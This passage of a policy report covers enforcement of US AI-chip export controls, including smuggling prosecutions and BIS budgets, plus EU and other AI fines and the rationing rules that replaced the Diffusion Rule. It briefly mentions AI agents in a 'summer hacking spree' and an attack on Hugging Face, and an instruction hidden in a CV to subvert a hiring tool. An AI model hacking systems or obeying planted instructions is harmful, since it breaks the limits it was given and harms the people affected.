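Reporting laws work on companies that want to comply, but smugglers report nothing, so investigators have to find diverted chips through sales records, inspections and intercepted shipments. The United States has the most experience of punishing chip smuggling. European regulators can impose much larger fines on AI developers than American states can, but most of those powers are new.

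### American tools, from questions to prosecution

BIS can use any of the tools below without starting at the mildest, and it often uses several against one company.

| Tool | Effect | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and end-use checks | The company explains its purchases and shows officials the goods | No evidence of a breach; abroad, the host government's cooperation |
| Letter to one company | The company needs a licence for sales that others can make freely | An unacceptable risk, with no fault on the company's part |
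| Temporary denial order | The company may not take part in trade covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for 180 days, renewable | A need to prevent an imminent violation |
| Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send the company covered items | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it acts against US security or foreign policy |
| Civil penalty | $374,474 per violation (2025 figure) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | A violation; usually no proof of intent |
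| Prosecution | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that the person acted wilfully |

If BIS cannot confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine, it can add the buyer to its Unverified List. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exceptions for that buyer and must get a signed statement from it before making other shipments. A buyer that keeps inspectors out can therefore lose supplies even if BIS never proves a diversion.

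A denial order is broader than the Entity List while it lasts, because it also stops the company from exporting. Entity List restrictions have no end date. A committee of several government departments can add a company to the list by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove one. BIS can also deny export privileges for up to ten years after a criminal conviction.

If a reseller sends H200s to a German firm without finding out that the firm's parent is in Shanghai, BIS can fine the reseller even if the mistake was honest. To convict the reseller, prosecutors would have to show that it knew its conduct was unlawful, though not that it knew which regulation it broke. Under the remote-access rule, even a civil case needs evidence of the seller's state of mind, because the licence requirement depends on "knowledge" of the data centre's large Chinese customers.

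BIS's penalty guidelines set a lower starting fine for companies that report their own violations. The table shows the starting fine for a $10 million shipment, which BIS then adjusts for factors such as cooperation and past conduct.

| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious violation | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

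Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of its shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Neither case concerned finished AI chips. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) called earlier penalties "anemic". The U.S. *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports an eighteenfold increase in export penalties since the Biden administration. A few large settlements can produce much of such an increase, so the figure is weak evidence of how many violators BIS catches.

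### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Shipping papers misdescribed the goods and their recipients.

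KEDT (2025) reported that prosecutors traced more than $50 million in wire transfers back to China, and that a US attorney called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources".

Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, faced related charges. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be supplying customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped organise inspections of the relabelled goods and told inspectors not to mention China. He is also accused of discussing a false story to recover equipment the authorities had detained.

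The authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips. The department did not explain in its announcement what first led investigators to the network, but they got physical evidence from shipments detained before leaving the country. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and his company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. His sentencing was set for February 2026. The allegations against Gong and Yuan were unproven when the department announced them.

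### The Super Micro servers

A larger case began with servers that a manufacturer had sold openly. The indictment covers three men linked to Super Micro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang from its Taiwan office, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged route:

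1. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and claimed to be their end user.
2. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan.
3. The servers went on to the buyer in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said that all of them reached China, but they value the American-assembled servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 at $510 million or more. At an assumed $320,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 1,600 servers, or nearly 13,000 chips.

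In August 2025, the defendants allegedly first used the replica servers to deceive Super Micro's compliance team. The team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Sun and others prepared some of the replicas again that December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras filmed them using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

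Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and EconoTimes reports that he must testify if prosecutors ask him to. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro and say its compliance staff were among those deceived.

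In smaller cases, defendants also allegedly relied on a buyer that looked respectable. In Tampa, the alleged front was Janford Realtor, which the U.S. Department of Justice says never took part in a property deal. It allegedly helped send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s, Fortune (2026) reported. In another case, defendants allegedly used the names of Thai companies as purchasers. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes the alleged smuggling of $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

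Until November 2026, a shipment to those countries often needed no licence, so its papers could look valid when it left the United States. The new licence requirement gives BIS a chance to question the buyer before the goods leave, although an American-owned front company would still be exempt.

Taiwan, like the United States, is prosecuting breaches. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 Nvidia B300 servers, 74 of which had allegedly entered China, according to EconoTimes.

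### The Megaspeed inquiry

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, shows that an inquiry can take a long time even when officials have a suspect. Most of the dates below come from the two departments' joint statement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | It asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
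| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the criminal investigation |
| Late 2026 | The United States blacklists Megaspeed |
| 8 December 2026 | A new indictment in the Super Micro case alleges diversion on Megaspeed's behalf |

The new indictment adds a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case against Liaw and Chang. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that they diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Shao allegedly financed the purchases and used his own companies to hide who had ordered the servers. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that one of those companies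 develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems and that Shao is a fugitive.

These are allegations. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and is not one of the three defendants. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang, who led the company, of direct involvement. The blacklisting required only reasonable cause, so it does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that police in Singapore found no offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive but warned her and barred her from returning. Investigations in Singapore continue.

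Nvidia cut Megaspeed off within about a month of the request for records, while the government blacklisted it almost a year and a half after the inspection. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) that the Commerce Department had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, which may partly explain the delay. Prosecutors often want to avoid public steps that could warn suspects, but a quiet investigation also leaves other suppliers free to sell to the company.

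### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, relied on public evidence such as press accounts of individual deals. It estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about deals that never became public.

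SemiAnalysis's later estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts covers all the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s draws about 14, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 860,000 to 1.2 million chips. If the estimate includes cooling, the number of chips is lower. The two estimates cover different periods, but both imply a trade much larger than the prosecuted cases. At $40,000 a chip, even the whole $2.5 billion Super Micro purchase comes to 62,500 chips, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the SemiAnalysis total.

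The joint statement listed 17 defendants in six semiconductor investigations under the Trump administration. BIS supports these investigations and also polices exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

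Congress has given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more money, but less than it requested. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions. Congress provided $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). That sum is less than half the value of the servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025. For fiscal 2027, BIS has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, 57 posts to develop leads and cases, and 38 specialised engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

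Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That may be true in cases against large manufacturers, but it is less likely in cases against shell companies, where the main results are seized chips and prison sentences. The domestic agents also cannot replace officers abroad, because the alleged switch from real servers to replicas took place in Southeast Asia. Location checks could help those officers decide which sites to visit first.

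### What a company with €10 billion in turnover could pay

Fines under the European laws rise with a company's worldwide turnover. The table gives the maximum for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, using approximate exchange rates. Where a law sets both a fixed sum and a percentage, the higher figure applies to a company of this size.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this company | In force? |
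|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €700 million | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | Since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | In practice from December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | €15 million or 2.5% | €250 million | From 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2, "essential" operators | At least €10 million or 2% | €200 million or more | Yes, through national laws |
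| NIS2, "important" operators | At least €7 million or 1.4% | €140 million or more | Yes, through national laws |
| British network security regulations of 2018 | £17 million | About €20 million | Yes |
| British Bill, as introduced | £17 million or 4% | €400 million | No |
| China's Cybersecurity Law, failure to protect a network | 10 million yuan | About €1.2 million | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About €0.9 million each | Yes |
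| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About €0.9 million, then €2.6 million | From January 2027 |

NIS2 sets a minimum level for the maximum fine, and member states can set theirs higher. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since September 2026, but the article on fines applies only from December 2027. The British Bill as introduced also allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover (€1 billion for a company with a turnover of €10 billion) for disobeying a government direction on national security.

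Some fines in China can exceed the 10 million yuan limit. If a critical infrastructure operator uses equipment that has not passed a required security review, officials can fine it up to ten times the purchase price. A bank that spent $10 million on such servers could owe $100 million. Breaching the Personal Information Protection Law can lead to a fine of 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. For a company with €10 billion in worldwide sales, that would be €500 million if officials counted all of those sales.

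One event can lead to fines under several laws. Suppose this company suffered the theft of weights near Amsterdam described earlier, and investigators found its security inadequate. It could be fined up to €300 million under the AI Act and €200 million or more under NIS2. From December 2027, a flaw in its app could add €250 million, for a total of about €750 million. The actual penalty would almost certainly be much smaller, because EU law requires fines to be proportionate. The theft alone would not justify a fine, because the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken its duties intentionally or negligently.

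The Commission can also order providers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models. Under NIS2, if an essential operator ignores other measures, the authorities can seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from exercising management functions. In the United States, a government contractor that knowingly misstates its security can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

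### Which powers authorities have used

The United States has used every tool in its export control system against chip sellers or other technology companies. It also applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Micron and Nvidia have already lost sales because of China's restrictions on them, and China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022 for breaking data and cybersecurity laws. The EU's AI Office has received incident reports from OpenAI, but it has had the power to fine developers for only four months, which is little time to complete an investigation.

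American states can also sue without waiting for AI-specific rules to mature. California has sued OpenAI over what Johnson called its agents' "summer hacking spree". The lawsuit matters because SB 53 is poorly suited to these incidents. Its reporting duty may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and its maximum penalty of $1 million is less than an hour's turnover for a company that makes €10 billion a year. California's general law on unfair competition allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can exceed SB 53's maximum in total if a court counts each affected customer separately. Courts can also order a company to change its practices, and a lawsuit can make public internal documents about a system's known weaknesses.

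A lawsuit is slower than a regulator's order, and its outcome is less certain. California would have to connect what OpenAI did or failed to do with a legal duty, and judges have few precedents involving autonomous agents.

### What deters a breach

For a smuggler, the size of the fine matters only if the authorities are likely to collect it. Suppose a broker can make $2 million by diverting $10 million worth of chips bought with its own money. If it is caught, it loses the chips and pays the maximum civil penalty of $20 million. The deal stops being profitable once the chance of detection exceeds about 6 per cent:

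$2 million ÷ ($2 million + $10 million + $20 million) = 6.25 per cent

If the broker's company has no assets to pay the fine, the figure rises to about 17 per cent, because the broker can lose only the chips. If the Chinese buyer has paid in advance, as in the Houston case, the broker may not bear even that loss. The broker still risks prison, but a person living outside the United States can often avoid it, as Chang and Shao have so far. More inspections and better records would therefore deter small brokers more than a higher maximum fine would.

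A data-centre operator has more to lose because it needs spare parts, repairs and new generations of chips. A supply ban can damage its business even without a conviction. The threat is weaker if the operator can order through a new company, which customer checks help to prevent.

Manufacturers have assets to seize and reputations to protect, so large civil penalties can influence them. But they may not know where their chips end up. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". This defence is reasonable when a distant buyer lies, but less so after clear warnings. According to Oreskovic, Huang has also said that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes. A supplier that stops selling to such a customer can stop a suspected diversion long before prosecutors are ready to bring charges.

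For a large AI developer, losing access to a market can cost more than any likely fine. If the company with €10 billion in turnover made a fifth of its sales in the EU, an order withdrawing its models there would cost about €167 million in revenue a month. The loss would exceed the AI Act's maximum fine for a general-purpose model in less than two months. The Commission would need strong evidence to justify such an order, since it would also cut off European customers who had done nothing wrong.

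## How governments weigh security against innovation

Companies that break the rules face fines and blacklists, but even those that obey them face delayed sales and lose staff time. The most ambitious US attempt to balance these burdens against security was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have rationed AI chips to most of the world. A new administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply.

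### The decisions behind a security rule

Raising the threshold at which a rule applies spares more ordinary business but also lets more buyers who might do harm avoid the rule. Numerical thresholds are popular because companies can check them without a legal opinion, but companies can also design products to fit just under them, as Nvidia did with the H20. These thresholds also become outdated quickly. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chipmakers, told BIS that the TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. After such a rise, a fixed limit on a buyer's total TPP allows about a quarter as many chips.

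Exempting small firms helps those least able to afford compliance, but a firm's size is a poor measure of the risk it poses, since a small data centre can hold a complete copy of a leading model. Exemptions based on nationality, such as the one for American-owned buyers in Malaysia, are quick to apply, but they disadvantage local competitors and encourage the use of front companies. Exemptions for harmless uses, such as product recommendations, are better targeted but harder to police.

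Governments also have to decide how quickly a rule takes effect. A long transition gives honest companies time to adapt but lets others stockpile. A sudden change prevents stockpiling but can be expensive. After the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip by letter in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The EU gave companies more time when it postponed its rules for hiring tools and similar systems by 16 months, but the AI Act's security duties won't apply to those systems in the meantime.

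Finally, a government can prescribe specific security measures or require a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. If the rules require windowless server rooms and a guard patrol, companies and inspectors both know what compliance involves. But attackers change their methods faster than agencies amend regulations, so a site can comply and still be insecure. A requirement for "adequate" protection, as in the EU AI Act, lets engineers choose better methods. But a company may not learn that its choice was inadequate until a regulator objects, and a small firm has less money for legal advice beforehand.

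### How the Diffusion Rule rationed chips

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS reasoned that sending advanced chips or model weights abroad, even to an ally, increased the risk of theft or diversion. It also accepted that foreign companies would find valuable uses for AI that American firms would miss, and that American developers might need large data centres overseas to stay ahead. Because training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, BIS could let moderate quantities go almost anywhere and keep the largest clusters in places it trusted. The rule put no new restrictions on using a finished model through an app or programming interface.

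Exporters would have needed a licence to send the most powerful chips (entry 3A090.a) to any country. Companies in 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally have used an exception if they had no parent company outside the group. They would have had to certify that they would not pass the chips, or rent enough computing power to train a leading model, to anyone outside it. Licence applications for China and the other D:5 countries would still have faced a presumption of denial. All remaining countries, including India and Poland, would have had a quota.

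The table converts the main limits into H200s, at 15,824 TPP each.

| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | Total TPP | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| One rationed country, for all of 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| One approved company in one rationed country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
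| The same company, in 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country had used up its allocation, then refuse further applications. Small orders needed no licence, and BIS planned to count only licensed chips against the allocation. Approved companies had their own quotas, which BIS set about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. It published these quotas three years ahead so that companies could plan.

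The allocation was small for a country, whose universities, companies and cloud providers would have had to share the chips, but not for a single laboratory. Running in one cluster at 40 per cent of their dense 16-bit speed, 49,900 H200s could in about two months perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the same rule would have controlled a model's weights.

Large cloud companies from partner countries could get a single approval to build around the world, within geographical limits. An American provider that owned the equivalent of one million H200s, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 outside the partner countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one non-partner country. One American company could therefore have installed more chips in Malaysia than BIS planned to license for the whole country over three years.

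### What industry and allies objected to

Equal chip allocations made little sense for countries of very different sizes. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that India and Luxembourg would get the same amount. That amount, 49,900 H200s, is about one for every 14 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. A small country with cheap electricity might host data centres for its neighbours, but BIS did not base the allocations on that either.

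The choice of partners also offended allies. The rule left 19 NATO members, including Poland and Czechia, outside the favoured group (the association counted more than 20). It also split the European Union, with ten member states inside the group and 17 outside. On the day Washington announced the rule, the European Commission said it was concerned about limits on selected member states and their companies. BIS had explained that partner governments needed measures to prevent diversion and an environment in which companies would use AI to advance shared interests, but it did not explain its decision on each country, such as why it excluded Poland and included Spain.

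The association's economic objections varied in strength. It warned that applicants would file early and ask for too much, to secure a share or block a rival. BIS had partly addressed this by requiring a firm purchase order and limiting most licences to a year, but a large cloud company with genuine orders could still have used up a country's allocation. The association also feared that chips would count against the allocation each time they crossed a border during manufacture. BIS had largely addressed this with an exception for private companies that develop, produce or store chips, though it did not cover repairs.

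The association called BIS's claim that the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected "simply incorrect", and said the controls also reached gaming and other consumer products. That overstates the effect, because BIS extended an existing exception for chips not meant for data centres to almost every country. But the association had a good case on data-centre chips. Even a Polish hospital group with no interest in training a leading model would have needed to qualify for the small-order exception or apply for a licence.

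Industry's most serious warning was that customers whose supply was rationed would turn to Chinese suppliers. The association cited Alibaba's and Huawei's expansion in foreign cloud markets. This shows that the two companies wanted those customers, but it doesn't show that they had enough advanced chips to supply them.

### Eighteen months without a settled policy

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and promised a replacement. In the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) emphasised its catch-all controls, which depend on what an exporter knows about a chip's use. An exporter therefore has to judge each buyer's intentions, which is less clear-cut than staying within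 a quota.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) classed the announcement as a rule. Commerce had argued that it had only announced the start of a longer process, but GAO replied that an order telling staff to stop enforcing the old rule was already final, since no draft or public consultation was attached to it. The old rule stayed in the regulations, and Commerce told GAO that it had not yet taken the formal steps needed to repeal it. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

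BIS repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. The Export Control Reform Act calls for controls that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", but for 18 months BIS neither enforced the published rule nor released a replacement. Companies signing contracts for data centres that would take years to build could lawfully rely on very little of this. The uncertainty was itself harmful and brought no extra security.

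### What replaced the rations

The November 2026 rule dropped the country quotas but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the exception for chip manufacturing. The table compares how the rules treat an order for 5,000 H200s, assuming that no restricted company is involved and that the buyer will not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The order is too large for the old small-order exception.

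| Buyer of 5,000 H200s | Diffusion Rule, as written | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No licence, but a certification | No licence |
| Polish company in Poland | Licence; approval presumed until the ration ran out | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence; approval presumed until the ration ran out | Licence |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | Licence with approval presumed, or advance approval | No licence, but the exporter reports the sale |
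| Chinese company in Shanghai | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence; case-by-case review with certifications |

The new system is less restrictive for Poland and American cloud companies, and it provides a way to export to China, which the Diffusion Rule almost entirely blocked. It is less clear whether a Malaysian company is better off. The company no longer competes for a share of a fixed national quota, but it has also lost the published figure that showed how much BIS was willing to approve.

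The administration combined these controls with export promotion. An executive order of 23 July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages for foreign customers. Each package must include hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and the government can then offer loans, guarantees and diplomatic backing. The companies must still comply with export controls.

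Under the Diffusion Rule, the US government tried to influence foreign AI development by limiting supply, while its exports programme aims to make American technology the easiest to buy. In announcing the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting sensitive technology. These aims can conflict, because an American group that wins a contract to equip a data centre now needs a chip licence if the owner is Indonesian but not if the owner is American. The rule therefore favours selling computing as a service over selling the equipment, although some governments want AI infrastructure so that they don't have to depend on a foreign owner.

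### What the January 2026 volume cap permits

Volume limits survive for direct sales to China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security caps at half the TPP shipped to American customers. If those customers have received one million H200s, the calculation is:

1,000,000 × 15,824 × 50% = 7.912 billion TPP, or 500,000 H200s

7.912 billion ÷ 36,000 ≈ 220,000 B200s

This is about ten times what the Diffusion Rule offered Poland for three years. The two limits work differently, however, because BIS would have presumed approval for Poland's chips, whereas it can refuse a licence for China even if exports are well below the cap.

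The 500,000 figure is also not annual, because the American total is cumulative and includes chips that customers have since retired. An H200 that an American company replaces with a newer chip still adds half a chip to China's allowance. The cap therefore stays high even after American customers switch to better chips, which is when a manufacturer would most want to sell its old model abroad.

Each eligible product has its own cap, so AMD's MI325X could add to the total. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad do not count toward any cap. The H200 figure is therefore not a forecast of sales or a limit on China's total computing power.

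The comparison with 220,000 B200s is also limited because TPP measures only calculation speed. By memory bandwidth, 500,000 H200s equal 300,000 B200s. In eight-chip servers, the H200s would also draw about 625 megawatts before cooling, compared with about 385 megawatts for 220,000 B200s. To match the newer chips' calculation speed, a Chinese company would need more than twice as many H200s and over 60 per cent more power.

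### The case for tight controls

Supporters of tight controls argue that China has talented researchers and ample electricity but cannot make enough advanced chips. In June 2025, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each chip performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so together they would total about 7.7 billion TPP. One million H200 sales in the United States would let BIS license about as much computing power for China as Huawei planned to produce in 910C chips in 2026.

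In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI compared the United States and China using a database of about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the database and China about 15 per cent. The database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners may disclose less about their machines. The true gap could therefore be narrower, but only a very large error would reverse the ranking.

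Some evidence suggests that scarce chips delay Chinese models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had returned to Nvidia's for training. But Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to try Huawei's chips, and slow data preparation also contributed to the delay. The case shows that Nvidia's chips are hard to replace for training, but not how much of the delay American controls caused.

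Smuggling weakens the argument for controls. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is roughly right, smugglers have brought more restricted Nvidia chips into China than the cap in the example would allow. Controls also give Huawei guaranteed customers who would otherwise prefer Nvidia. Even so, smuggled chips cost more, and their owners cannot count on repairs or a steady supply. The evidence for strict limits on China's access to the best chips is stronger than the evidence for rationing chips to countries such as Poland. Diversion through partner countries is a real risk, but BIS can address it by checking buyers, without capping what honest ones may purchase.

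### The case for selling widely

The opposing argument is that customers who build on American chips are harder for Chinese suppliers to win, because developers write software for the chips they have. Sales also fund the next generation of chips. When BIS opened case-by-case review for the H200 in January 2026, Kessler said that controlled sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

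Nvidia's accounts do not suggest that export controls have left it short of money. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, up 103 per cent on a year earlier, and data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110 per cent. Licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of total revenue. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put net income at $65.3 billion and the revenue forecast for the next quarter at about $130 billion. That forecast assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's official filing. The forecast includes an extra week of sales.

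Spending on research and development has risen too. Nvidia spent $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023, shortly after the first chip controls, and $12.9 billion two years later. Its accounts don't show what it would have spent without the controls. China provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in that later year, and 13 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter would be about $15 billion. Nvidia has lost some of that revenue, but it has had trouble meeting demand, so it probably sold many of the chips that it could not sell in China to other customers.

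Selling chips to China also may not keep Chinese customers, because the Chinese government restricts their purchases of foreign chips. A company that uses H200s today may have to switch to Huawei whenever officials decide that domestic supply is sufficient. The US import duty also makes the American chip less attractive.

The argument is stronger in countries where customers are free to choose. A cloud company in Brazil or Indonesia that faces unpredictable American licensing has a reason to ask Huawei for an offer. Huawei probably cannot fill many large foreign orders while Chinese demand exceeds its output, which gives the United States a temporary advantage. The United States would do more to keep these customers by deciding quickly on licences for vetted buyers than by allowing more sales to China.

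### The case for simpler security duties

Critics of European regulation argue that compliance takes a larger share of a small company's budget because much of the cost is fixed. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that, for a high-risk AI system worth €170,000, meeting the proposed requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. It put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance.

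For an 80-person company like the Irish maker of the hiring tool, the highest set-up figure comes to more than €4,100 per employee. For a company with 8,000 employees, it is about €41. The researchers modelled these costs three years before the EU adopted the final AI Act, and a firm that already runs a quality system for another purpose would pay much less. The estimates still show that the rules on building an administrative system deserve simplifying, because testing one product costs little compared with building the system around it.

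The AI Act lets small and medium-sized companies use simplified technical documents and gives them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a product under an authority's supervision. Their maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, whereas larger companies face the higher one. A small company with a turnover of €8 million would face a maximum fine of €240,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, instead of €15 million. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed extending some of these concessions to companies with fewer than 750 employees.

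Lower fines and later deadlines do not make compliance cheaper or simpler. A company given more time still has to build the same system, and a competitor that prepared on time has spent money for no advantage. Small firms also cannot reasonably expect weaker security tests, because an instruction hidden in a CV works just as well against a hiring tool from a company with 80 employees, and the rejected applicant suffers the same harm. Regulators could instead reduce the fixed costs of compliance by accepting one set of documents under several laws and publishing standard tests that small firms can run themselves.

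Relief for small companies also has to suit how they buy and sell. The Diffusion Rule's small-order exception allowed up to 1,699 H200s a year without a licence, a generous limit for a hospital or a start-up. But BIS restricted it to direct sales by exporters, which excluded the distributors from whom small organisations often buy their servers. Many of the buyers it seemed to suit best would have had to change supplier or apply for a licence.
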